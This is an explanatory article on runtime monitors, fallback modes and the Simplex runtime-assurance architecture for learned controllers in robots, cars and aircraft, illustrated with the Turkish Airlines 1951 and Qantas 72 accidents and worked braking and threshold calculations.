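# Runtime monitoring and safe fallback for AI-controlled physical systems

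## What a runtime monitor and a fallback do

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a machine during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when a check fails. In a fallback, the machine slows down, stops, switches to another controller or hands over to a person. Engineers have built both into aircraft and industrial plant for decades. They matter more now because learned controllers have begun to operate cyber-physical systems such as cars, drones, robots and chemical plants, in which software reads sensors and moves physical parts. A learned controller is control or perception software that developers train from data instead of writing rule by rule. Nobody can fully verify its behaviour before release, so some of the checking has to happen while the machine runs.

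### One trip round the control loop

A delivery robot is rolling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second towards a person who has stopped to read a phone. Perception software uses readings from the robot's camera and laser scanner to estimate that the object three metres ahead is probably a person standing still. Planning software decides to pass on the left. That decision becomes a command, here a pair of wheel speeds, which the motors (the actuators) carry out. As the robot moves, the sensors pick up a slightly different scene, and the loop repeats many times a second.

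A fault can enter at any of these steps and show up at another. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) divide such a machine into seven layers, from the motors up to human supervision, and trace how a bad sensor reading can distort the estimate, then the decision, and become visible only as a wrong movement. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information is also lost between steps. The perception software may have detected a person with only 60 per cent confidence, but if the planner receives just the label "person" or "clear", it cannot take that uncertainty into account.

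A monitor can sit at four points in the control loop. An input monitor checks the readings before the learned controller uses them. It checks whether the image is recent, whether the camera and scanner agree, and whether the scene resembles the training data (if it doesn't, it is called an out-of-distribution input). A model monitor typically reads the confidence score, which is the model's numerical estimate of its own certainty. A command monitor compares the commanded wheel speeds with a limit, such as walking pace within two metres of a person. A physical-state monitor uses measured speed, tilt and distance, regardless of what the software commanded. Monitors earlier in the loop give more warning, but their evidence is weaker. A tilt sensor can detect that the robot is tipping over without identifying the cause, but by then there is little time to respond.

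An alarm alone does not prevent harm, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats monitoring as one of three jobs. The other two are allowing or blocking each command and deciding what happens when the machine cannot carry on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, lists what designers should write down for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the delivery robot, one entry might cover the assumption that the camera image is fresh. The monitor reads the image's timestamp every 50 milliseconds, and the threshold is an age of 200 milliseconds. If the image reaches that age, the robot must start braking within another 100 milliseconds, and a remote operator must clear it before it moves again.

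Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller can propose any action, but its proposals reach the motors only while the checks pass. The Simplex architecture, the classic design of this kind, adds a simpler, verified safe controller that takes over when a check fails.

### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Testing alone can take too long to show that a machine is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving cars would need. If a car gets through any given mile without failure with probability R, then showing this with confidence C takes n failure-free miles, where n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that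 it does no worse. That would take a hundred cars, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Fleets have since grown, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported in September 2026 that its safety record covered more than 270 million driverless miles, with 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. This is substantial evidence, but it came from cars already in service on public roads, so a test before release could not have produced it. The arithmetic also holds only if the car stays the same. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. That seems too strict for a small repair, but a retrained network can behave differently in situations nobody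 thought to check.

Developers can reduce the miles of testing they need by staging difficult situations, but they then have difficulty knowing which faults remain. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives the extreme example of a test programme that finds only faults that would each appear once in 5,000 years. Fixing them may improve safety less than fixing a smaller number that would each appear once in five years. Testing will also miss many events that each occur once in 100 million miles, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) observes that there are so many kinds of these events that together they occur much more often. A high score for a model also doesn't show that the whole machine is safe. For example, a perception network that finds nearly every pedestrian in a set of test photographs provides little evidence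 about a robot with worn brakes and delayed images.

Monitors still depend on testing. No formal specification gives the exact confidence score at which a robot should brake, so engineers find it by pushing the machine towards failure and observing how the score changes.

### Three warning signs

Three weaknesses recur in accidents with automated machines. Two of them show up in a design review, before anything has moved.

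A machine depends on one sensor when a single wrong reading, with nothing to contradict it, is enough to produce a dangerous command, as on the Boeing 737 MAX. A machine with several sensors can be just as vulnerable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that sensors may share a clock, a power supply, a calibration procedure, a sensitivity to weather or a set of training data, so that one event can disable them all. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, glare from a low sun can blind all three of a delivery robot's cameras at once. Safeguards can fail in the same way, since a monitor that relies on the controller's own camera loses its input when the controller does.

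An override path lets a person or an independent device stop or replace the controller's commands. A path that cannot act in time counts as missing. An emergency button is of little use to an operator who lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it, and Surve and colleagues report that remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over.

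A reviewer with the wiring and software diagrams can look for both weaknesses by tracing each dangerous command back to the sensors it depends on, and each stop button's signal forward to the motors. A stop button whose signal passes through the learned controller's own computer is a problem. A trial with real operators is needed to find out whether they can react in time.

Commands that stay in effect after confidence falls are harder to catch. Suppose the delivery robot issues "pass on the left at 1.5 metres per second" while it has a clear view. Half a second later, glare fills the camera and the confidence score drops, but the wheels keep turning at the same speed because no new command has replaced the old one. This problem depends on the order and timing of events, so a parts list doesn't show it. Engineers find it in operating logs or by injecting delays and faults into a running machine.

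A reviewer can check whether each command has a lifetime, a limit on how long it may act without renewal from fresh data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends explicit limits on command lifetime and the age of data, and restricted operation once either limit is exceeded. A controller can still keep renewing the same bad command from a fresh but useless image, so the model's confidence score must also affect the command. However, that score may not match how often the model is right.

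### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is nearly always a good fallback for the delivery robot, because it stands on its own wheels and at worst becomes an obstacle. Other machines can't rely on stopping. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that researchers used the same terms for these differences in conflicting senses, and proposed stricter definitions. A system is fail-safe if, after a fault, it stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. It is fail-operational if it keeps working at full nominal performance, and fail-degraded if it keeps working safely at reduced performance.

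Each label applies to a particular part under a particular fault. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. When one motor fails, it produces no torque, so that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the specified torque, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely.

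An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its essential controls have to keep working until it lands. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) states the general rule that a design must be fail-operational when switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. The rule applies to a car on a motorway for several seconds, because something has to steer and brake until the car is out of the way. The stopped state it is meant to reach is called its minimal risk condition. A car stopped in a live traffic lane may have reached the least risky condition available and still be in danger.

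An emergency stop is harder to make safe on a walking robot than on a fixed industrial arm. On a fixed arm, the stop cuts the power through a pair of heavy-duty switches. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a Siemens reference design in which those switches fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. A walking robot falls over if its power is cut, possibly onto the person for whom it stopped. It has to keep its balance while braking, and if the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. The stop therefore relies on the robot's balancing software, for which nobody has established a failure rate. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft of a safety standard for industrial robots of this type, ISO 25785-1.

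### The time budget

A fallback must finish before the harm begins, so detection, decision and response must share a time budget that runs from the start of the fault to the harm. Carmakers use a formal version of this rule from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) summarises it, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. Moving functions onto one central computer shortens the delays, but it also creates a single point of failure and so a new common cause of failure for those functions.

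If the delivery robot's camera freezes with a person three metres ahead and braking takes 0.75 metres, the robot can roll another 2.25 metres before it must start to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, that leaves 1.5 seconds to detect the fault and decide what to do. This is ample time to check the age of the image, but a monitor that needs two seconds of video to detect a problem would be too slow, however accurate it may be.

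Ding and colleagues drew up a time budget for stopping a humanoid robot in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a curtain of light beams across the open side. When a person breaks a beam, the curtain responds in 11 milliseconds. The input module takes up to 10 more, the safety computer up to 40, the radio link up to 39 and reception on the robot up to 20. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's stopping time accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it. If the radio link takes the full 192 milliseconds that its timeout permits, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

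The standard for placing such curtains requires a gap between curtain and hazard of at least S = K × T + C, where K is an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far a body part can get through before the beams detect it. With a T of 1.1 seconds, the gap must be about 1.8 metres before adding C, and more if the robot is walking towards the person. A light curtain that responded instantly would shorten the gap by less than two centimetres, so in this cell it is far more useful to work on stopping faster than on detecting faster.

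### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. In a miss, the monitor doesn't trigger the fallback, so the harm that the fallback would have prevented occurs. In a false alarm, the monitor intervenes when nothing is wrong. This leads to lost deliveries and stranded robots, and over time operators stop believing the alarms if most of them are false. A false alarm can also cause an accident where stopping is itself risky.

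Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, measured the exchange rate. They took states from a humanoid's task of carrying an object away from a conveyor, triggered the stop from each state in simulation, and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance or fell or hit something. A neural network then learned to predict the outcome. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, the results were:

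| Threshold | False alarms (share of safe states flagged) | Misses (share of unsafe states passed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 38.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.49 | 21.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.51 | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.53 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.55 | 3.2% | 10.9% |
| 0.57 | 1.1% | 18.5% |

The middle rows look comfortable until one considers how rare danger usually is. Suppose that one state in a thousand is unsafe. At a threshold of 0.53, a monitor that checks 100,000 states will catch 94 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise some 6,400 false alarms along the way. (Here the problem was milder, since roughly three in ten of the states from this task were unsafe.)

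Results also vary with conditions. In five new runs on the physical robot, the monitor caught 94 per cent of unsafe states but also flagged 30 per cent of safe ones. In a separate simulation test, higher ground friction reduced the share of unsafe states it caught from 89 to 75 per cent. Sun and colleagues nonetheless argue that detection above 99 per cent satisfies SIL 2, a grade on the industrial scale of safety integrity. That claim is hard to accept because the figure comes from simulation, at a setting that flags more than a third of safe states. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, wrote that a learned monitor of this kind does not by itself provide an argument for certification.

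Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm or disruption the fallback causes. A delivery robot can use a sensitive monitor because unnecessary stops do little harm, but a humanoid in mid-step can tolerate far fewer false alarms. Designers can also grade the response, so that a weak alarm slows the machine and only a strong one stops it. Slowing down also gives a slower, more accurate monitor time to finish its check. At 0.5 metres per second, the delivery robot takes six seconds instead of two to cover the three metres to the person.

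## Sensor voting and watchdog timers before learned controllers, to 2009

Before learned controllers, runtime monitors in airliners and industrial plants compared sensors with one another, checked readings against other instruments and reacted when a signal stopped arriving. Engineers still use all of these methods. Two airline accidents, in October 2008 and February 2009, showed how they can fail.

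### Comparing sensors

Comparing two sensors that measure the same quantity can reveal that one is faulty, but not which one. If one altimeter reads 2,000 feet and the other reads −8, a comparator will raise an alarm because the readings differ by more than a set amount. The machine then has to do without both altimeters, find other evidence of which to trust, or leave the choice to a person.

With three sensors, the machine can use the median, or middle value. If the readings are 2.3, 2.4 and 50.6 degrees, the median is 2.4 and the wild reading has no effect. The average would be 18.4.

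Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so engineers must decide how large a difference counts as a fault and how long it must last. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident report on Qantas flight 72, describes Airbus's choices for the A330 airliner. The flight control computers compared three readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, 25 times a second. If one reading differed too much from the median for more than a second, the computers ignored its source for the rest of the flight. The delay kept them from rejecting a good sensor over a brief glitch, but they needed other protection during that second.

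Airbus applied the same principle to the computers. Each had a command channel and a monitor channel. The two channels had separate processors and power supplies, and different teams wrote their software. If the channels disagreed for long enough, another computer took over.

Voting works only if the faulty sensors are in the minority. The A330 had one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the correct left-hand sensor. This happened in December 1991 during a test flight of the A340, which shared the design. Airbus rewrote the algorithm, and the rewrite introduced the flaw that later caused the Qantas accident.

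### Estimating a reading from other instruments

A machine can also check a sensor by calculating what the sensor should read. In steady flight with the wings level, an aircraft's angle of attack is roughly its pitch (how far the nose points above the horizon) minus its climb angle. An aircraft holding its altitude with its nose two degrees up has an angle of attack of about two degrees, so a reading of 50 degrees must be wrong.

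An estimate of this kind can break a tie between two sensors. It also gives some protection against common-cause failures, because ice that jams two angle-of-attack sensors does not affect a gyroscope. However, it is less accurate in gusts and sharp manoeuvres, and its accuracy depends on the readings used to calculate it. On Qantas 72, the faulty unit also sent out bad pitch data, so a useful check would have needed pitch data from another unit.

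According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, comparing pitch with angle of attack was one of the features that, in hindsight, would have prevented the flaw or reduced its effects. The Bureau adds that every extra check adds complexity and new chances for error, and that the designers had not identified a need for this one.

### When the signal stops

A watchdog timer is a countdown that the controller must keep restarting, for example every 100 milliseconds. If the software crashes or gets stuck, the countdown reaches zero and the timer resets the computer, cuts the power or switches to a backup. A receiver can monitor incoming messages the same way, by restarting a countdown each time a message arrives.

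A watchdog timer detects a missing message, but not a wrong one that arrives on time. The A330's air data units, which supplied the flight computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack, could fail in both ways. In a fault known as dozing, which investigators considered benign, a unit stopped sending anything. On Qantas 72, a unit kept transmitting on schedule and labelled its false readings as valid, so a timer would not have detected the fault.

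Once a signal has stopped, the machine still has to do something with its motors, valves or control surfaces. It has three main options:

| Response | Where it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Short gaps, when conditions change slowly | The value stays in use after conditions have changed |
| Go to neutral | Actuators whose zero position is harmless, such as a delivery robot's wheels | A car whose steering returns to straight ahead on a bend leaves the road |
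| Enter a safe state | Machines with a stable condition that needs no further commands, such as a burner whose spring-loaded fuel valve closes | Getting there takes time, and an aircraft in flight has no such state |

Designers often combine these responses, using a short hold followed by a safe state. The length of the hold is then the command lifetime. If conditions can change by at most r per second and the machine can tolerate an error of e, the old value is usable for at most e/r seconds. Suppose the delivery robot leaves a margin of 0.3 metres when it passes a person, and the person could step towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The robot's command to pass should then expire after 0.2 seconds unless fresh data renew it. Stale commands are a particular problem for robots run by large learned models, which can be slow to produce the next command.

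The same limit applies to a stored sensor reading. Airbus judged that the A330 could rely on an old angle-of-attack value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring. That was a sensible period, but a designer must also decide what evidence the system needs before it accepts a new value.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

If two sensors fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p². For p = 0.0001, that is one in 100 million. But real sensors share causes of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on this problem, beginning with an American reactor safety study in 1975.

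A simple method, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes, divides each sensor's failures into two groups. A share b comes from common causes such as vibration, temperature, miscalibration or poor maintenance. The remaining share, 1 − b, comes from faults in that sensor alone. The pair is lost if a common cause strikes or if both sensors happen to fail separately:

P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

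With p = 0.0001 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.00001 and the second is 0.0000000081. The total is about one in 100,000, a thousand times higher than with full independence and only ten times lower than with a single sensor.

A third sensor of the same type hardly changes this result. It shrinks the second term, which was already negligible, and leaves the first unchanged because the method assumes that a common cause disables every sensor at once. The third sensor still helps identify which one has failed. To make losing all the sensors less likely, engineers have to reduce b. If b falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk drops to about one in a million. Common causes remain the main risk until b is about as small as p, which here means one failure in 10,000.

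Engineers reduce b by making the duplicates different. On the A330, Airbus used different hardware and software for the primary and secondary flight computers, put them in separate places and left their clocks unsynchronised. The benefit of such differences is hard to measure, especially for software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues point to a lack of data for estimating how often redundant programs fail together in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022). For a programming error, b can be close to 1, because identical programs that receive the same input make the same mistake.

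### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were hurt. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio echo from the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one marked its reading as unusable. The left altimeter read −8 feet but marked the reading as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch.

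The autothrottle normally reduces thrust to idle just before touchdown, when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are far enough out and a few other conditions hold. At about 2,000 feet, the false reading met the height condition and the thrust levers moved back to idle. The pilots had reason to find this normal, because air traffic control had lined the aircraft up above its descent path and it needed to lose both height and speed. Meanwhile, the autopilot used the correct height from the right-hand altimeter and kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose further as the speed fell.

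The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, while the crew were still working through the landing checklist. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet and 107 knots, the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers a little over halfway forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. One pilot disconnected it three seconds after the warning, but nobody applied full thrust until six seconds after that. By then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

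The pilots could override the autothrottle by switching it off, but pushing the levers was not enough because the automatic command returned as soon as they let go. A command lifetime would not have helped, because the altimeter's fresh but false readings kept renewing the idle command.

Comparing the two altimeters' readings could have kept the thrust on. From 2006, Boeing fitted new 737s with software that allowed the landing mode only if the two readings agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use the software because they had a different make of autothrottle. Tests after the accident found that the software did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

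The altimeter fault was also frequent. Flight data from the aircraft contained 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, or about one every 23 flight hours by the Dutch Safety Board's calculation. Pilots had reported only a few of them. The autothrottle had entered the landing mode too early on each of the two days before the crash, and both crews disconnected it and landed safely. Boeing had reviewed two similar incidents in 2004 and concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene.

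That made the pilots the fallback for a fault that their manuals did not explain. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, calls the accident an "automation surprise". The Board gave the crew's part more weight than Boeing's reasoning might suggest. It found that the crew had failed to monitor the speed and should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because their preparations were incomplete. The balance between crew error and technical faults remains in dispute. *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (NL Times, 2020) covered allegations of American influence on the report and compared the case with the 737 MAX. The Board replied that it had weighed all comments independently.

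The Board made 11 recommendations:

- Boeing should make the radio altimeters more reliable, and the American and European regulators should ensure that the autothrottle and flight management computer no longer responded wrongly to false heights.
- Boeing and both regulators should assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it worked.
- Boeing should review its procedure for an approaching stall, and aviation authorities should require pilots to practise recovery regularly.
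- Three recommendations asked regulators, Boeing and Turkish Airlines to improve the reporting of faults, and another asked the airline to correct its safety programme.
- The last two asked Dutch air traffic control to bring its approach procedures into line with international ones and the Dutch inspectorate to check that it followed them.

### Qantas 72

The Qantas aircraft compared readings from three air data units, but one faulty unit still caused an accident. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when the unit began to send brief false readings, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

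For most quantities, the A330's computers used the median of the three readings. For angle of attack, because of the sideslip problem, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and relied on all three only to detect a fault. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting how fast the value could change. Simulations by Airbus reconstructed what happened before the first dive:

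| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Within 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (a second spike) | 2.3° | 26° (the new average) |

The computers never rejected the faulty unit because each spike lasted less than a second. An angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean an imminent stall, so the computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees to bring the nose down. The captain's control stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

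The duplicate computers did not prevent a second dive. During the first, the command and monitor channels disagreed because they had sampled the spike at slightly different moments, and control passed to other computers. Those computers ran the same algorithm on the same data and pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later. Further disagreements then switched the aircraft to a simpler control mode with fewer automatic protections, which limited the potential for more dives of the same size.

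The crew could have stopped the false air data by switching off the unit, but no warning or procedure called for it. Two other flights suggest that a procedure makes the response much faster. In 2006, when the same unit failed in the same way, the crew took 30 minutes to find it and switch it off. In December 2008, after Airbus had issued instructions, another Qantas crew did it in 28 seconds. The same response on Qantas 72 would have shut off the unit about a minute and a half before the first dive.

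The safety analysis had considered a false angle of attack from two units at once and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. That estimate may well have been correct, but the analysis had missed the possibility that a single unit could produce two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that such spikes had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the certification limit for an event of this severity.

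The Bureau made no formal recommendations because it was satisfied with the repairs under way. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a sensor whose readings oscillate. Northrop Grumman, which made the air data units, improved their self-test so that a unit that detects certain transmission failures stops transmitting instead of sending misleading data. The Bureau also listed lessons for manufacturers. Designers should expect new patterns of bad data and test a range of inputs in every mode of operation, especially during transitions between modes. Units should check their data at each key stage of processing.

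### What carries over to learned controllers

In both accidents, the software in the autothrottle and the flight computers followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and neither system used AI.

Some of the remedies apply directly to learned controllers. The faulty altimeter itself labeled the height of −8 feet "valid", just as a model whose output is in doubt produces its own confidence score, so a monitor needs evidence from another source. A machine also needs a check before it leaves a fallback. For example, a delivery robot that slowed down because of glare on its camera should not return to full speed after one good image. An override should disconnect the automatic command so that a person does not have to keep counteracting it.

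Voting is harder to transfer to learned planners because two planners can disagree and both be right, whereas three working altimeters should give nearly the same height. If one planner proposes to pass a pedestrian on the left and the other on the right, averaging their paths steers the vehicle straight at the pedestrian. Planners trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A designer can instead check each proposed command against a physical limit and keep a simpler controller ready to take over.

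## The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance, from the 1990s

The Simplex architecture pairs a controller that nobody can fully verify with a verified safe controller, and switches between them. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two practical needs: trying out new, complex controllers on machines where a failure could be dangerous, and updating control software without stopping the machine. Engineers now apply the same design to learned controllers. Runtime assurance is the broader term for any method that guarantees safety during operation by monitoring and intervening.

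### A safe controller in reserve

In each control cycle, both controllers receive the machine's state (its position, speed and so on) and compute a command. A monitor checks whether the machine would still be safe after carrying out the learned controller's command. If so, a switch passes that command to the motors; otherwise, it passes the safe controller's command. The safe controller only has to prevent harm, so it can be slow and clumsy, and it is simple enough to verify.

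The monitor checks only where the learned controller's command would take the machine, not how the controller produced it. Musau (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, built a framework for learned controllers on this principle. Engineers can therefore retrain a network without repeating the safety proof, although retraining may invalidate the evidence from earlier test miles.

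The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the central claim for such designs, that a properly verified mechanism guarantees safety for the entire system, for all time, whichever controller it supervises. This is attractive in commercial aviation, where regulators ask for evidence about any dangerous failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. The tutorial adds that designers still need some confidence in the main controller. For example, a delivery robot would spend most of its time braking if its learned controller kept steering it toward hazards.

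### The recoverable set

A runtime monitor has to check whether the machine is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the safe controller can prevent harm. A monitor that responds only after the machine breaks a safety rule acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot avoid a crash, because even with good brakes (6 metres per second squared) it would need 167 metres to stop.

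The set of recoverable states is simple for a car that can only brake. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). If a fixed obstacle lies at distance s, the state is recoverable as long as s ≥ v²/(2a), or v ≤ √(2as). At 10 metres from the obstacle, with the same brakes, the car's speed can be at most 11 metres per second.

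The recoverable set depends on the safe controller. A controller that can brake and steer around the obstacle has a larger set than one that can only brake, and worn brakes shrink the set for both. The set must also be invariant, meaning that once the safe controller takes over inside it, the machine never leaves it. It is hard to find a set that is provably invariant and still large enough for the learned controller to operate usefully.

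### Computing the set

One method uses a Lyapunov function, V, an energy-like quantity that always decreases while the safe controller is running. A machine that starts in the region where V is below a given level therefore stays in that region.

Hobbs and colleagues work through the case of a weight with position x₁ and speed x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The safe controller accelerates the weight by −x₁ − x₂, which has the effect of a damped spring. Their Lyapunov function is

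V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the safe controller, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The region where V ≤ 1 is an ellipse inside the permitted square, so every state in the ellipse is recoverable. During operation, the monitor only has to calculate V and compare it with 1.

This simple check makes the monitor more cautious than it needs to be. A weight at rest at x₁ = 0.95 has a V of 1.08, so the monitor would intervene, even though the safe controller could bring the weight back to the centre without breaking either limit. For a complicated machine, it may also be hard to find any Lyapunov function.

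Reachability analysis predicts where the machine can go. In the simplest form, the monitor simulates the safe controller for a few seconds from the current state. It checks that every predicted state obeys the limits and that the final state lies in a small region where the machine can remain safely for as long as necessary. A car might stop off the road, while an aeroplane, which cannot stop, might circle at a safe height. If a new prediction fails the check, the machine can still follow the most recent one that passed.

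Simulation works better than a stored formula for complicated machines and changing surroundings. However, its errors grow as it predicts further ahead, and a simulation that checks only separate instants can miss a brief violation between them. It also starts from a single state, which the sensors may have measured slightly wrong. To allow for this, engineers can simulate a range of starting states and conditions at once and draw a boundary around all the possible outcomes. The boundary is always somewhat too wide, and the excess grows with each step, so long predictions become overcautious. These calculations can overload a small onboard computer, so engineers often do them in advance and store the results.

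### How early to switch

At the very edge of the recoverable set, a car needs full braking at once. No real car can deliver this, because the monitor takes time to react and the brakes take time to build up force. Let t_monitor be the longest time between the car reaching the switching distance and the monitor's decision, including any wait for the next check. Let t_actuator be the time from that decision to full braking. At constant speed, the car covers v(t_monitor + t_actuator) before it begins to slow. Adding the stopping distance gives the switching distance:

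d = v(t_monitor + t_actuator) + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second, with delays of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car covers 6 metres during the delays and 18.75 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch at least 24.75 metres before the obstacle. If it switched at 18.75 metres, the edge of the recoverable set, the car would hit the obstacle at about 8.5 metres per second, or 30 kilometres per hour.

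The figure of 24.75 metres includes no margin for sensor error. If the distance sensor can read a metre too long, the monitor needs another metre. Other changes matter more:

| Situation | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| As calculated | 24.75 m |
| Monitor twice as fast (0.05 seconds) | 24.0 m |
| True speed 5 per cent above the measured speed | 27.0 m |
| Learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delays | 28.1 m |
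| Wet road that halves the braking to 3 m/s² | 43.5 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 87.0 m |

The fourth row is easy to overlook because the formula assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. An unverified controller may be accelerating the car during that time, and a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume that it is. The table also shows that a faster monitor helps little in this case, while knowing the state of the road helps a great deal.

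### Handing control back

After the safe controller has dealt with the danger, the switch can return control as soon as the state looks safe or wait until some further condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues call these designs unlatched and latched. An unlatched switch can produce a cycle of interventions. Suppose the car's brakes achieve 8 metres per second squared, which is better than the designer assumed. By the time the car has slowed to about 8 metres per second, 9 metres from the obstacle, it is again outside its switching distance. An unlatched switch would return control to the same software that was driving at the obstacle, and the monitor would soon have to intervene again. Rapid switching also wears out actuators and jolts passengers. This is one reason some designers prefer a filter that adjusts the controller's commands over a switch that replaces the controller.

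A common remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). The safe controller may take over anywhere in a wide recoverable set, but it returns control only after the robot reaches a small core region close to the path. Other designs return control after a fixed time, or after a person inspects and resets the machine.

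The machine's state alone may not be enough to justify handing control back to the learned controller. If a gust of wind pushed a drone to the edge of its recoverable set, the learned controller can reasonably resume once the drone is back in the middle. But if a failing camera caused the problem, the learned controller will probably steer the drone to the edge again. The release condition should therefore also cover whatever triggered the switch.

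### Auto GCAS, a system in service

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground, usually because the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and its page *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this type, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

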